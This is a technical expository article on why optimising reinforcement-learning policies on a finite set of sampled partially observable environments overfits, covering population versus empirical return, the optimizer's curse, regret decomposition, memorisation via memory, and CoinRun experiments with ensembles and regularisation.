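# Population and empirical return in reinforcement learning on sampled partially observable environments: why optimising the training set overfits, and how to measure and narrow the gap

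## Environments drawn from a prior, and the two averages a policy can be scored by

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing its next action, from rewards rather than from labelled answers. A developer usually wants one policy to work in many situations, such as every level a game can generate or every floor a walking robot may have to cross, but can train it on only some of them. Each policy therefore has two scores. The developer cares about the policy's average reward over all the situations it might meet, and estimates it with the average over the training situations, which the developer can compute. Training raises this estimate, but a policy can improve on the training situations without improving on any others.

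### A single level

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) tested its ideas on CoinRun, a platform-game benchmark. In a small game of the same style, a character stands at a junction between an upper and a lower tunnel. One tunnel leads to a coin and the other drops into a pit. Further on, a saw blade rises and falls behind a wall. The screen shows only the junction, not the pit or the saw.

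The usual model of such a level is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three rules. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. The reward rule gives the expected reward for taking an action in a state. The observation rule gives the probability of each observation, given the action just taken and the state it led to. The model also includes a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. In the game, the state is everything the machine holds in memory, including the blade position, while the observation is the picture on the screen. If the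 picture showed the whole state, the model would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP.

An episode is one run of the level. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The history is the record of observations, actions and rewards so far in an episode. A policy with memory can base its action on all of it, whereas a memoryless policy can use only the current observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that, without memory, does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Choosing at random among actions helps somewhat, since a deterministic rule tends to trap the robot in a loop, but acting well takes memory. Some policies compromise by using only recent history. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) studies policies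 that use the last m steps, and programs that play Atari games commonly keep the last four frames.

Histories get long, so it helps to summarise them with a belief, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. The probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Each update applies the transition rule to the old belief, weights each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales so that the total is 1. The history contains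 no further information about the current state, so an optimal policy can act on the belief alone.

### Many levels, and one large POMDP

The game now generates its levels by drawing them from a probability distribution P, called the prior. Each level is an environment and a separate POMDP. Training and test levels are independent draws from P. In the toy game, 60% of levels have the pit in the lower tunnel and 40% have it in the upper one, and the blade runs faster in some levels than in others.

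The policy now lacks two kinds of information. The blade's current height is part of the state inside the environment and changes during play. Which tunnel has the pit depends on the environment and stays the same for the whole episode. *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) makes the same distinction, separating problems that hide only the state, only the task, or both. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) gives the physical example of a legged robot, which can rarely measure how slippery the floor is and has to infer it from how its own movements turn out.

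Both layers fit into a single POMDP. Let its state be the pair (M, s), where M is the identity of the environment and s is the state inside it. At the start of an episode, chance draws M from P and then draws s from the starting distribution of M. After each action M stays put, s moves by M's transition rule, and M's other rules supply the observation and the reward. The policy receives the observation and the reward but never M itself. (The environments have to share their sets of actions and observations, or one policy could not run in all of them.)

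This rewriting leaves each policy's expected return unchanged. The probability that a policy π produces a particular trajectory in the large POMDP is the sum, over environments M, of P(M) times the probability of that trajectory in M. Drawing an environment and then playing it gives the same mixture. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds its formalism on this step and calls the identity M the "context". Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, write out the construction for MDPs, but their distribution describes the uncertainty that remains after seeing the training data, whereas P is the process that generates the levels.

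The belief in the large POMDP ranges over pairs. With the reward counted as part of the observation o, it updates by

b′(M, s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a; M) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a; M) · b(M, s).

The best policy over the prior generally uses the history, even when each environment would be easy to solve without it. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) points out that if the state inside each environment is visible, the current state and a belief about the environment are enough to act well. If the state is hidden, the policy may need a belief about it too. Memory is unnecessary only in special cases, such as when the observation shows both the environment's identity and its state.

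Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, give an example in which the best policy over the prior is not optimal in any single environment. A goal lies somewhere on a semicircle, and its position differs between environments. The best policy over the prior searches along the arc, then goes directly to the goal once it has found it. In any one environment, the best route is a straight line from the start to the goal.

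This formulation appears in several literatures under different names. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the treatment of unknown parameters as hidden states to the control literature of the 1960s, and the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which adds the belief about those parameters to the state, to Duff in 2002. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) was motivated by website visitors, whose behaviour depends on their age, location and device. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) instead uses "context" to mean the information a policy acts on, which in a POMDP can be the history. Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning, who aim to learn a procedure that adapts quickly to new tasks, call the environments tasks and, according to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement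 Learning* (2023), a distribution over POMDPs a meta-POMDP. Procedurally generated games then made the setting easy to test. In Procgen, a suite of such games, a seed determines each level, and the standard protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full distribution.

### Population return and empirical return

Write V(π, M) for the expected return of policy π in environment M. The population return is its average over the prior:

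J(π) = E[V(π, M)], with M drawn from P.

A developer who has drawn N training environments M₁, M₂ and so on can compute the empirical return instead:

Ĵ(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ V(π, Mᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

The generalisation gap is Ĵ(π) − J(π), which is positive when the training set flatters the policy.

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, define the same two averages with costs in place of rewards, which matches the terminology of supervised learning. In supervised learning, a model's population risk is its expected loss on a fresh example, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the training examples. With costs as negative rewards, a policy's population risk is −J and its empirical risk is −Ĵ. A whole environment corresponds to a single example, such as one labelled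 photograph for an image classifier.

An environment can be run for any number of episodes, unlike a photograph with its single label, so it is easy to misjudge how much data there is. Tamar and colleagues let the learner interact with its N training simulators without limit, but the sample size in their analysis is still N. Similarly, the Procgen protocol runs for 25 million steps on a sample of 200 levels from the prior.

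The toy game, without the blade, shows how the two averages can differ. Getting the coin gives a reward of 1, and a fall gives −0.5 and returns the character to the junction. The episode ends when the character gets the coin or after two tries. Suppose the developer draws five training levels and four of them have the pit below, which happens about one time in four.

| Policy | Return if the pit is below | Return if the pit is above | J | Ĵ on the five levels |
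|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the upper tunnel | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Take the upper tunnel with probability 0.63 at each try | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Try the upper tunnel, switch after a fall | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The junction looks the same on both tries, so only a policy with memory can switch. The random policy in the middle row is the best memoryless policy on the prior, but its population return is half that of the policy that switches. The other memoryless policy, the fixed choice, scores higher than the random one on the five sampled levels but lower over the whole prior.

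The policy in the bottom row is Bayes-optimal for this game, meaning it has the highest population return among all policies that may use the history. A policy's regret is J of the Bayes-optimal policy minus J of that policy. Always taking the upper tunnel has a regret of 0.6. A player who already knew where the pit was would collect 1 in every level, which is 0.2 more than the Bayes-optimal policy collects on average. Regret doesn't include this 0.2, because any policy that starts without knowing where the pit is must lose at least that much on average in finding out.

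Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy in realistic problems, so it serves mainly as a benchmark. According to the *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* survey, in a Bayes-adaptive MDP built on |S| ordinary states, up to |S|^t combinations of state and belief are reachable at step t, which is ten billion for ten states and ten steps.

The empirical return Ĵ is what J would be if the prior put probability 1/N on each of the N training environments and nothing on any other. The training set therefore also defines a large POMDP, but one with only N possible environment identities. A perfect optimiser of Ĵ would find the Bayes-optimal policy for this POMDP, which achieves the highest Ĵ any policy can reach.

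### Too few levels, too few episodes, and frozen dice

The score a developer measures differs from J even when the policy was fixed before anyone saw any data, and the difference can have separate causes.

One source of error in Ĵ is that the training set holds only N environments. If A is the variance of V(π, M) as M varies over the prior, then Ĵ has variance A/N around J, so its typical error is √(A/N). For the policy that always goes up, A is 0.96, and the typical error is about 0.44 with five environments and 0.07 with 200. The error is smaller for a policy that does about equally well in every environment. For the policy that switches, A is only 0.06, and the typical error with 200 environments is under 0.02.

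Another is that V(π, Mᵢ) is itself an expectation, and a developer estimates it from finitely many episodes. Put the blade back, moving at random, and two runs of the same policy in the same level can end differently. Let B be the average variance of the return within an environment. With K fresh episodes in each of N environments, the measured average has variance

A/N + B/(N·K).

Running more episodes on the same environments shrinks the right-hand term but does not change the left-hand one. A developer who plays five levels a million times each will know Ĵ almost exactly, but will know J hardly better than before.

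The last source of error is randomness that is not redrawn. An instance is an environment together with a fixed set of random numbers, so the same actions always lead to the same outcome. In the game, the blade would repeat its timings every time the level loads. Bertran and colleagues define an instance as a function from sequences of actions to sequences of states, observations and rewards. Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, show that any POMDP can be treated this way. Their simulator generates no random numbers itself and instead takes a number p between 0 and 1 as an input. If the next state should be s′ with probability one third and s″ otherwise, it returns s′ whenever p is at most one third. If all the p's are drawn in advance and stored as part of the starting state, every later transition is deterministic, and each policy keeps its expected return over fresh draws. Ng and Jordan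 fixed the random numbers so that the average return over a fixed set of these scenarios would be a deterministic function of the policy, which ordinary optimisation methods can search.

Once a level's randomness is frozen, replaying the level no longer improves the estimate. With one instance per environment and a deterministic policy, the variance is (A + B)/N however many episodes the developer runs. Whether 200 levels are 200 environments or 200 instances depends on how the simulator handles its random numbers, and papers differ on how to treat them. Bertran and colleagues model training levels as instances. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* acknowledges that the random seed could count as part of an environment's identity, but excludes it because nobody controls the randomness outside a simulator. That reasoning fits a robot walking on gravel. Instances are the better model for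 a game that reloads the same seed, where a policy with memory can also memorise what repeats.

These errors do not bias Ĵ(π) for a policy fixed in advance, since its average over possible training sets equals J(π). Bertran and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sets of independently drawn instances. The equality is no longer guaranteed once a developer uses Ĵ to choose the policy.

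## Why the policy that scores best in training can score worse afterwards

In the tunnel game without the blade, suppose the developer considers only two policies, always taking the upper tunnel and always taking the lower one. Their expected returns over the prior are 0.2 and −0.2 respectively. The developer draws five levels, tests both policies on them and keeps the one with the higher score.

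Each policy's score on five levels is right on average, but the developer keeps the policy that scores best, whose score is too high on average. Over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, that score averages 0.40, twice what the better policy earns on new levels. The kept policy averages only 0.07 on new levels, because the lower tunnel happens to score better on about one training set in three.

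### The winner's score is too high on average

The general proof is short. Whatever the training set turns out to be, the highest empirical return is at least as high as the empirical return of any particular policy π. Now average both sides over possible training sets. If nobody used the training set to pick π, the average of Ĵ(π) is J(π), so the average of the highest empirical return is at least J(π). This holds for every π, including the best one:

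E[max Ĵ] ≥ max J.

*Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) proves the same inequality for costs, where the optimised average is too low instead of too high. The paper explains this as a kind of inside information, because the optimiser only has to hedge against what is in the sample, while a good decision has to hedge against everything that could happen. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the problem, so it applies to neural-network policies as well as to a choice between two tunnels.

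Mak and colleagues also prove that the expected bias never increases as the sample grows. A policy's average return over N + 1 environments equals the mean of the N + 1 averages that each leave out one environment, and a single policy cannot score higher on average than separate policies chosen for each of them. But the bias may shrink slowly. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (Dentcheva and Lin, 2021) found in numerical experiments that it could still be significant at large sample sizes.

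*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect as a disappointment that decision-makers should expect even when every estimate is unbiased. For three equally good options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper puts the average disappointment at 0.85. It drops to 0.54 when the options' true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart, because noise then rarely changes which option ranks first.

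More candidates make the bias larger. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) simulated 1,000 web advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50%, and showed each one to 100 visitors. The highest measured click rate overestimated the true rate by more than 15 percentage points. Picking that advertisement still does no harm, because all 1,000 are equally good, so an inflated score does not by itself mean a bad choice. Decomposing the regret shows how the two problems are related.

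### Splitting the regret

Write π* for the Bayes-optimal policy and π̂ for the policy that comes out of training. The regret of π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting the two empirical returns gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The bracket J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) is sampling error. The training environments may be harder or easier for π* than the average environment under the prior, but the difference averages to zero over possible training sets, because π* depends on the prior and not on the sample.

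The bracket Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is the difference in return between the two policies on the training set. If π̂ maximises empirical return, the bracket is zero or negative, because π* cannot have a higher empirical return than π̂.

What remains, Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), is the generalisation gap of the trained policy.

Averaged over training sets, the expected regret of the empirical maximiser is at most its expected gap. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) derives this bound for supervised learning in the same way. If we keep the comparison bracket instead of dropping it, the expected gap exactly equals the upward bias of the winning score plus the expected regret. In the tunnel game, with the better of the two fixed policies in place of π*, the gap of 0.33 consists of 0.20 of bias and 0.13 of regret, while in van Hasselt's advertisement example the whole gap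 is bias.

Training a neural network rarely produces the exact maximiser. The optimiser can get stuck in a local optimum, and practitioners often stop it before it reaches even that (*On the Algorithmic Stability and Generalization of Adaptive Optimization Methods*, 2022). The comparison bracket can then be positive, but it cannot exceed the amount by which π̂ falls short of the highest possible Ĵ. Adding the expected shortfall to the expected gap restores the bound.

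These statements are about averages over training sets, but a developer has only one. A cruder argument covers that case. Suppose that the class of policies the optimiser searches contains π*, and that on this training set Ĵ differs from J by at most ε for every policy in the class. Then the first and last brackets are each at most ε, so the regret of the maximiser is at most 2ε. The regret can be as large as this bound. If a policy worth 0.80 and another worth 0.70 both score 0.75 in training, each estimate is off by only 0.05, but choosing the second policy gives a regret of 0.10. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) proves the same bound for policies optimised in an inaccurate model of an MDP and then used in the real one.

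### A tag and a hidden prize

We can compute all of these quantities in a small example. Each environment shows the policy a tag, such as a symbol on a wall, and hides a prize on the left or right with equal chance. The tag has nothing to do with where the prize is. The policy can guess a side, for a return of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Or it can look first, which always finds the prize but gives a return of only 0.9 because looking takes time.

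Guessing is worth 0.5 on average, so the Bayes-optimal policy ignores the tag and always looks. Its population return is 0.9.

Now suppose the developer has n training environments for every tag, with n between 1 and 9, and the optimiser finds the exact empirical maximiser. It can treat each tag separately. If k of the n environments with a given tag have the prize on the left, then for that tag guessing left scores k/n in training, guessing right scores 1 − k/n, and looking scores 0.9. Guessing beats looking only if more than 90% of the prizes are on one side. With nine environments or fewer, the largest share short of unanimity is 8/9, or about 0.89, so the maximiser memorises a side for a tag only when all n prizes are on that side.

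The chance that all n prizes are on the left is 2^(−n), and the same goes for the right, so the maximiser memorises a tag with probability 2^(1−n). A memorised tag scores 1 in training but 0.5 on new environments, where the prize is as likely to be on the other side. Every other tag scores 0.9 on both. Therefore

expected training return = 0.9 + 0.1 · 2^(1−n),

expected population return = 0.9 − 0.4 · 2^(1−n),

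and the expected gap between them is 0.5 · 2^(1−n) = 2^(−n).

| Environments per tag, n | Share of tags memorised | Training return | Population return | Gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.9125 | 0.85 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.90625 | 0.875 | 0.03125 | 0.025 |

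From the top of the table to the bottom, the training return falls while the policy gets better. With one environment per tag, the maximiser has a perfect training score but does no better than a coin flip afterwards. A developer who used training return to compare runs on training sets of different sizes would pick the worst policy. The theorem of Mak and colleagues rules out a rise in training return down the table whenever the optimiser is exact.

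The inflated training score is also a poor guide to the regret. At n = 4, the training return is only 0.0125 above the best policy's expected return, but the regret is four times as large, at 0.05. Together they make up the gap of 0.0625.

The bound of 2ε is much looser here because it has to cover policies that the optimiser would never choose. The policy with the largest error in its training score never looks and guesses the majority side for every tag. At n = 4 it scores about 0.69 in training and 0.5 on new environments, an error of about 0.19, so the bound on regret is 0.375, while the true regret is 0.05.

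### Ten observations make 1,024 tags

With only a few tags, a developer could collect more environments, but the number needed grows quickly when the tag is a sequence of observations. If the tag is the colours of ten doors along a corridor, each red or blue, a policy that remembers the whole sequence can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 tags. Four environments per tag then means 4,096 training environments, and the maximiser still earns only 0.85. Each additional door doubles the number of environments needed to stay in the same row of the table, so twenty doors would require about four million.

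Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the developer can distribute environments evenly across tags. Independent draws from the prior would give some tags eight environments and others one. With 4,096 independent draws, the expected population return is about 0.81, assuming the policy looks whenever it encounters a tag absent from training.

Tamar and colleagues prove a worst-case result using a related construction. Each of their environments has a binary identifier of T digits, which the policy can usually read off from the states it visits, and the right final action depends on the identifier. They show that the regret of the empirical maximiser can stay above a fixed amount with high probability even when N = 2^T. This regret comes from identifiers missing from the training set, for which the policy cannot know the right action, whereas the problem in the tag example comes from tags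 that appear in the training set too few times.

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in a planner for POMDPs. The planner samples a few hundred scenarios from its current belief and looks for the policy with the highest average return over them. Each scenario is an instance with its random numbers fixed in advance. In one test, an adventurer stands at one end of a row of five cells, with a treasure at the other end. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the adventurer's vehicle, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. The treasure is worth between 101 and 150, and a noisy sensor reports its value. The best policy is to stay put and earn 0.

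The planner received 500 scenarios in each of 1,000 runs. When the treasure could have only two values, and so the sensor only two readings, the planner always chose to stay. With 50 possible readings, it chose to drive off about half the time. The scenarios split up by reading, so each reading had about 250 scenarios in the first case and ten or fewer in the second. With so few, the vehicle often survives by luck in the sample, and the planner underestimates the risk. Its average return in the second case was −6.06, against 0 with a penalty on large policies. Like the tag, the sensor reading can divide the sample into groups too small for reliable estimates.

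### A better optimiser can make a worse policy

In the earlier case of three environments per tag, with 1,024 tags, about 256 of the tags will be unanimous. Even if the optimiser has already found the policy that looks every time, which scores 0.9 both in training and on new environments, it can still raise Ĵ by replacing a look with a guess on one of the unanimous tags. Each replacement adds about 0.0001 to the training return and takes about 0.0004 off the population return. Replacing the look on half of the unanimous tags gives a training return of 0.9125 and a population return of 0.85, and replacing it on all of them gives 0.925 and 0.8.

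More computing time or a better algorithm therefore makes the policy perform worse after training here, and the training return would not show it. Arumugam and colleagues call the corresponding problem in learned models "planner overfitting". In small random MDPs with little data, they got better results in the real environment by planning with a shorter horizon than the true one, or by forcing the planned policy to act at random some of the time. Both changes keep the planner from fully optimising against its model.

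Less optimisation can also produce a worse policy. A policy that starts by guessing at random scores 0.5, and it needs optimisation to discover that looking scores 0.9. Up to that point, Ĵ and J rise together. Whether stopping early helps depends on whether the algorithm learns to look before it memorises the tags. If looking is hard to discover and memorising is easy, stopping early may leave a policy that has memorised its tags but has not learned to look.

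Some theory supports short training in supervised learning. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) proves that, in a broad range of settings, the gap for a model trained by stochastic gradient steps vanishes as the sample grows, provided the number of steps is proportional to the number of examples. An arbitrary algorithm has no such guarantee, since it could memorise the training set.

### When the maximiser is safe

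In any one environment of the example, the correct guess earns 1 and looking earns 0.9. Looking is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning best on average over the prior, without being the best policy in any single environment. A small sample can always make some guess appear better than looking.

If a correct guess instead earns only 0.8, looking becomes the best choice in every environment. It then scores highest in every sample, so one environment per tag is enough to identify it as the best choice. Van Hasselt's theorem gives the general condition for the bias to disappear, which is that every truly best option has the highest estimate in the sample with probability one. A policy that is best in every environment meets this condition automatically.

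Even if the highest training return is unbiased, a policy that achieves it can do badly on new environments when several policies tie. Suppose a correct guess gives a return of 0.9, the same as looking. The highest training return is then 0.9 on every possible training set, so it has no bias. But with one environment per tag, a policy that memorises the answers ties with the one that looks, and its return on new environments is only 0.45. Whether training selects the better policy then depends on how the tie is broken.

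The other remedy is a training set that is large relative to the class of policies. With 20 environments per tag, a guess beats looking only if at least 19 of the prizes are on the same side, which happens for about one tag in 25,000. But the number of environments per tag depends on the class. The same 4,096 environments give four per tag for a policy that remembers all ten doors, and about 2,048 per tag for a policy that sees only the last door. With the second policy, a guess beats looking only if more than 90% of about 2,048 randomly placed prizes are on the same side.

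Ng and Jordan state this dependence precisely for problems with two actions. They measure a policy class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. The class of policies that can choose left or right separately for each of the 1,024 sequences has dimension 1,024, and the class of policies that see only the last door has dimension 2. The number of scenarios that is enough to make Ĵ accurate for every policy in the class at once grows polynomially with this dimension and does not depend on how complicated the POMDP is.

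A smaller class can exclude good policies as well as bad ones. The bound of Arumugam and colleagues has an extra term for this, the difference in return between the best policy overall and the best policy in the class. Enlarging the class can only reduce that term, but it can also increase the largest estimation error. In the tag example, forgetting the doors doesn't lower the best population return, because looking works without them. In the tunnel game, however, restricting the class to memoryless policies halves the best population return.

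## How memory lets a policy recognise its training environments

In the tunnel game, a policy that remembers a fall can switch tunnels, which doubles the best population return. We can add a row of bushes that the character walks past on the way to the junction. Their arrangement differs in every level and has nothing to do with the pit. The bushes are off the screen by the time the character reaches the junction, so a memoryless policy cannot use them, but a policy that can remember falls can also remember the bushes.

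On the five training levels, the policy that switches after a fall scores 0.9. A policy that recognises each level by its bushes goes straight to the coin and scores 1. Suppose that on new levels this second policy treats unfamiliar bushes like the most similar ones from training, and so takes the upper tunnel four times in five. It then picks the right tunnel in 56% of new levels and falls in the other 44%. Its training return does not determine what it does after a fall, because a policy that has memorised the levels never falls in training. If it tries the same tunnel again, its population return is 0.12.

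### Replayed levels follow different rules

Bertran and colleagues analyse this conflict using instances, which are levels with their random numbers fixed. We can picture an instance as a tree in which play starts at the root, each action follows one branch, and every node has a fixed state, observation and reward. CoinRun has seven actions and an average episode lasts 45 to 50 frames, so a single level contains about 10^38 paths, but a policy needs to learn only one good path.

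When the policy replays an instance, the current state and action no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose the saw blade moves at random. In the original POMDP, a character standing in front of the blade faces the same odds whenever the blade is at that height. In an instance, the sequence of actions so far determines the blade's next move, so two visits to the same state can have different but predictable outcomes.

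With a finite set of instances, the only uncertainty is which instance the policy is in and where it is in that instance's tree. The probability of the next outcome is an average over the instances compatible with the history. The history therefore helps to predict the future even if the policy knows the current state, so the process is no longer Markov. A short history, like the earlier row of coloured doors, can be enough to identify the instance.

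Some of the clues are visual, such as CoinRun's background theme, which stays the same throughout a level. Others are events, such as meeting two enemies before the first platform, which might happen in only one training level. A developer can vary the backgrounds, but Bertran and colleagues point out that events are harder to deal with, because the policy may need to remember them to infer the hidden state.

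The distortion shrinks as the training set grows, until the set is indistinguishable from the original POMDP. Bertran and colleagues prove that the transition probabilities equal those of the original POMDP when averaged over all the instance sets that could have produced a given history.

### The correct belief can lose in training

A belief about the hidden state is enough to act optimally in the original POMDP, but on a finite set of instances the best policy can instead use a belief about which instance it is in and how far along the tree it is. Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy restricted to the belief about the state can never beat the best instance-based policy on the training set and may do worse. The restricted policy can still do better on the true POMDP.

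The example has a single, fully visible state. A player repeatedly chooses one of several buttons to press, and one button gives a reward more often than the others. Suppose there are ten buttons, the first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. Always pressing the first button earns an average of 0.6 per press, and no policy has a higher expected reward on fresh draws.

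Once the random numbers are fixed, at least one button gives a reward at 99.6% of the points in the tree, so a policy that has learned a single instance can earn almost 1 per press. It needs memory, if only to count its presses, because the screen never changes. If the policy chose at random among the rewarding buttons, replaying the same sequence on a fresh instance earns only 0.43 per press. As the number of buttons grows, the training return approaches 1 and the return on fresh instances approaches 0.4, the expected reward of the worse buttons.

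Bertran and colleagues also give a bound on the gap. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the set of training instances and the trained policy. If the policy would have come out the same whatever the training set, the mutual information MI is zero. For returns within a range of width C,

average gap ≤ √(2C² · MI / N),

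where the average is over training sets and MI is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The paper states this bound for the average absolute difference between the two returns, which cannot be right. A policy chosen in advance has zero MI, so the bound would be zero, but its empirical return still varies around its population return. The proof relies on a theorem by Xu and Raginsky that limits the size of the average gap, in which positive and negative errors cancel.

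### CoinRun with 500 levels and with unlimited levels

To test the theory, Bertran and colleagues trained policies on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames. The policy sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. An image network processes it and passes the result to an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal state carries information from earlier frames. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, so an average return of 9.74 means the policy reached the coin in 97.4% of episodes.

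One comparison policy had an unlimited supply of training levels. The others were trained on the 500 levels with different methods meant to prevent overfitting. Weight decay penalises large network weights, and Cutout blanks out parts of the image during training.

| Method | Return on the 500 levels | Return on new levels | Gap | Extra frames to reach the coin, on the 500 levels | Difference from the unlimited-level policy, on new levels |
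|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 ± 0.09 | 7.47 ± 0.25 | 2.27 | – | 0.57 |
| Weight decay | 9.56 ± 0.14 | 7.49 ± 0.22 | 2.07 | 1.34 | 0.19 |
| Weight decay and Cutout | 9.36 ± 0.15 | 7.99 ± 0.20 | 1.37 | 3.30 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble | 9.54 ± 0.13 | 8.23 ± 0.18 | 1.31 | 2.73 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 ± 0.14 | 9.05 ± 0.23 | 0.09 | 4.65 | – |

The extra frames are relative to the baseline, on levels where the policy reached the coin. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often two policies choose each action over a level, where 0 means no difference.

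The policy with the lowest return on the 500 levels has the highest return on new ones. If we take the unlimited-level policy as a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal one, we can fill in the earlier decomposition of regret. The sampling error is 9.05 − 9.14 = −0.09, the difference in training return is 9.14 − 9.74 = −0.60, and the baseline's gap is 2.27, which add up to a regret of 1.58. A developer who chose between these two policies by their return on the 500 levels would pick the baseline and get 1.58 less return on new levels.

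The unlimited-level policy was also more cautious, taking 4.65 more frames on average to reach the coin on the 500 levels, though the difference varied between levels with a standard deviation of about 8 frames. Bertran and colleagues compare the baseline to a speedrunner, a player who has memorised a game and can take a running jump knowing that the landing spot will be clear. On new levels, where neither policy has this foreknowledge, the difference was only 1.51 frames.

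Weight decay hardly changed the policy's return on new levels, though it brought the policy's action frequencies much closer to those of the policy trained on unlimited levels. Action frequencies are a weak substitute for return because they are averaged over a whole level, so they can match even if the policy jumps at the wrong moments.

With returns between 0 and 10 and 500 levels, the bound permits an average gap of 2.27, the same as the baseline's, once the policy holds about 13 nats (19 bits) of information about the training set, which is very little for a neural network. At 250 nats, or half a nat per level, the bound reaches 10 and no longer rules anything out, because no gap can be larger than that. The bound explains why dependence on the training set matters, but it is unlikely to certify that a large network is safe from overfitting.

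Every policy in the experiment has the same LSTM. Without a memoryless policy to compare with, the results cannot show how much of the gap comes from memory and how much from clues on a single screen.

### Letting ten policies vote

Bertran and colleagues designed the ensemble in the table to make knowledge of individual levels less useful. They split the training levels into ten groups. The groups share the image network and the LSTM, but each has its own output layer, which turns the shared representation into action probabilities and learns only from the levels in its group. A consensus policy averages the ten sets of probabilities.

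The consensus policy plays every training episode and any new level. Suppose a blind jump is safe in one level and the output layer for that level's group has learned to make it every time, while the other nine layers would make it with probability 0.2. The consensus makes the jump with probability 0.28. What the group's own layer has learned about the level therefore rarely determines the action, and most of its training data comes from more careful play. Because the consensus chose the actions, each update must be corrected by weighting the data by how likely the group's own policy was to choose the same actions.

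The return on new levels was lower when each group's own policy, rather than the consensus policy, played its training episodes. The ten action output layers also ended up less alike than under consensus play, where their weights had a typical cosine similarity of 0.92. So splitting the levels into groups is not enough, and the voting during data collection also matters.

On new levels, the ensemble reduced the baseline's regret of 1.58 by 0.76, or about half. Its lead over Cutout is only 0.24, with margins of about 0.2 on both figures. The method also assumes that each group is large enough to represent the game's hidden dynamics. Ten groups of 50 levels may be enough in CoinRun, but a developer with only 50 levels in total would have five per group.

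### Can the network tell which level it is in?

Researchers have since tried to measure recognition directly. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) measures how well a classifier can identify the current level from the network's internal state, which includes its memory if the network is recurrent. With 200 equally likely levels, the information this state carries about the level ranges from 0, if it reveals nothing, to about 5.3 nats, if the classifier is always right.

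Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar measure to policies trained on Procgen. Many reinforcement-learning programs have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return, and the two often share most of their network. When the networks were separate, the actor's features held 20% less information about the level than the shared features had, and the critic's held 35% more. This information is more useful to the critic because the return it predicts depends on what lies ahead in that particular level. These actors saw only the current screen, so a policy can pick up a good deal about the level without memory.

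Both papers put this quantity into the bound in place of the mutual information between policy and training set. The two can differ greatly, because this quantity is at most ln N nats for N levels, while a policy can store a separate fact about every level. In the earlier tag example with twenty doors, a policy could memorise the prize's side for each of 1,024 training tags and guess on new tags. Its gap is about 0.5, but the substituted bound allows at most 0.23. The measurement is still a useful warning sign, but it does not guarantee a small gap.

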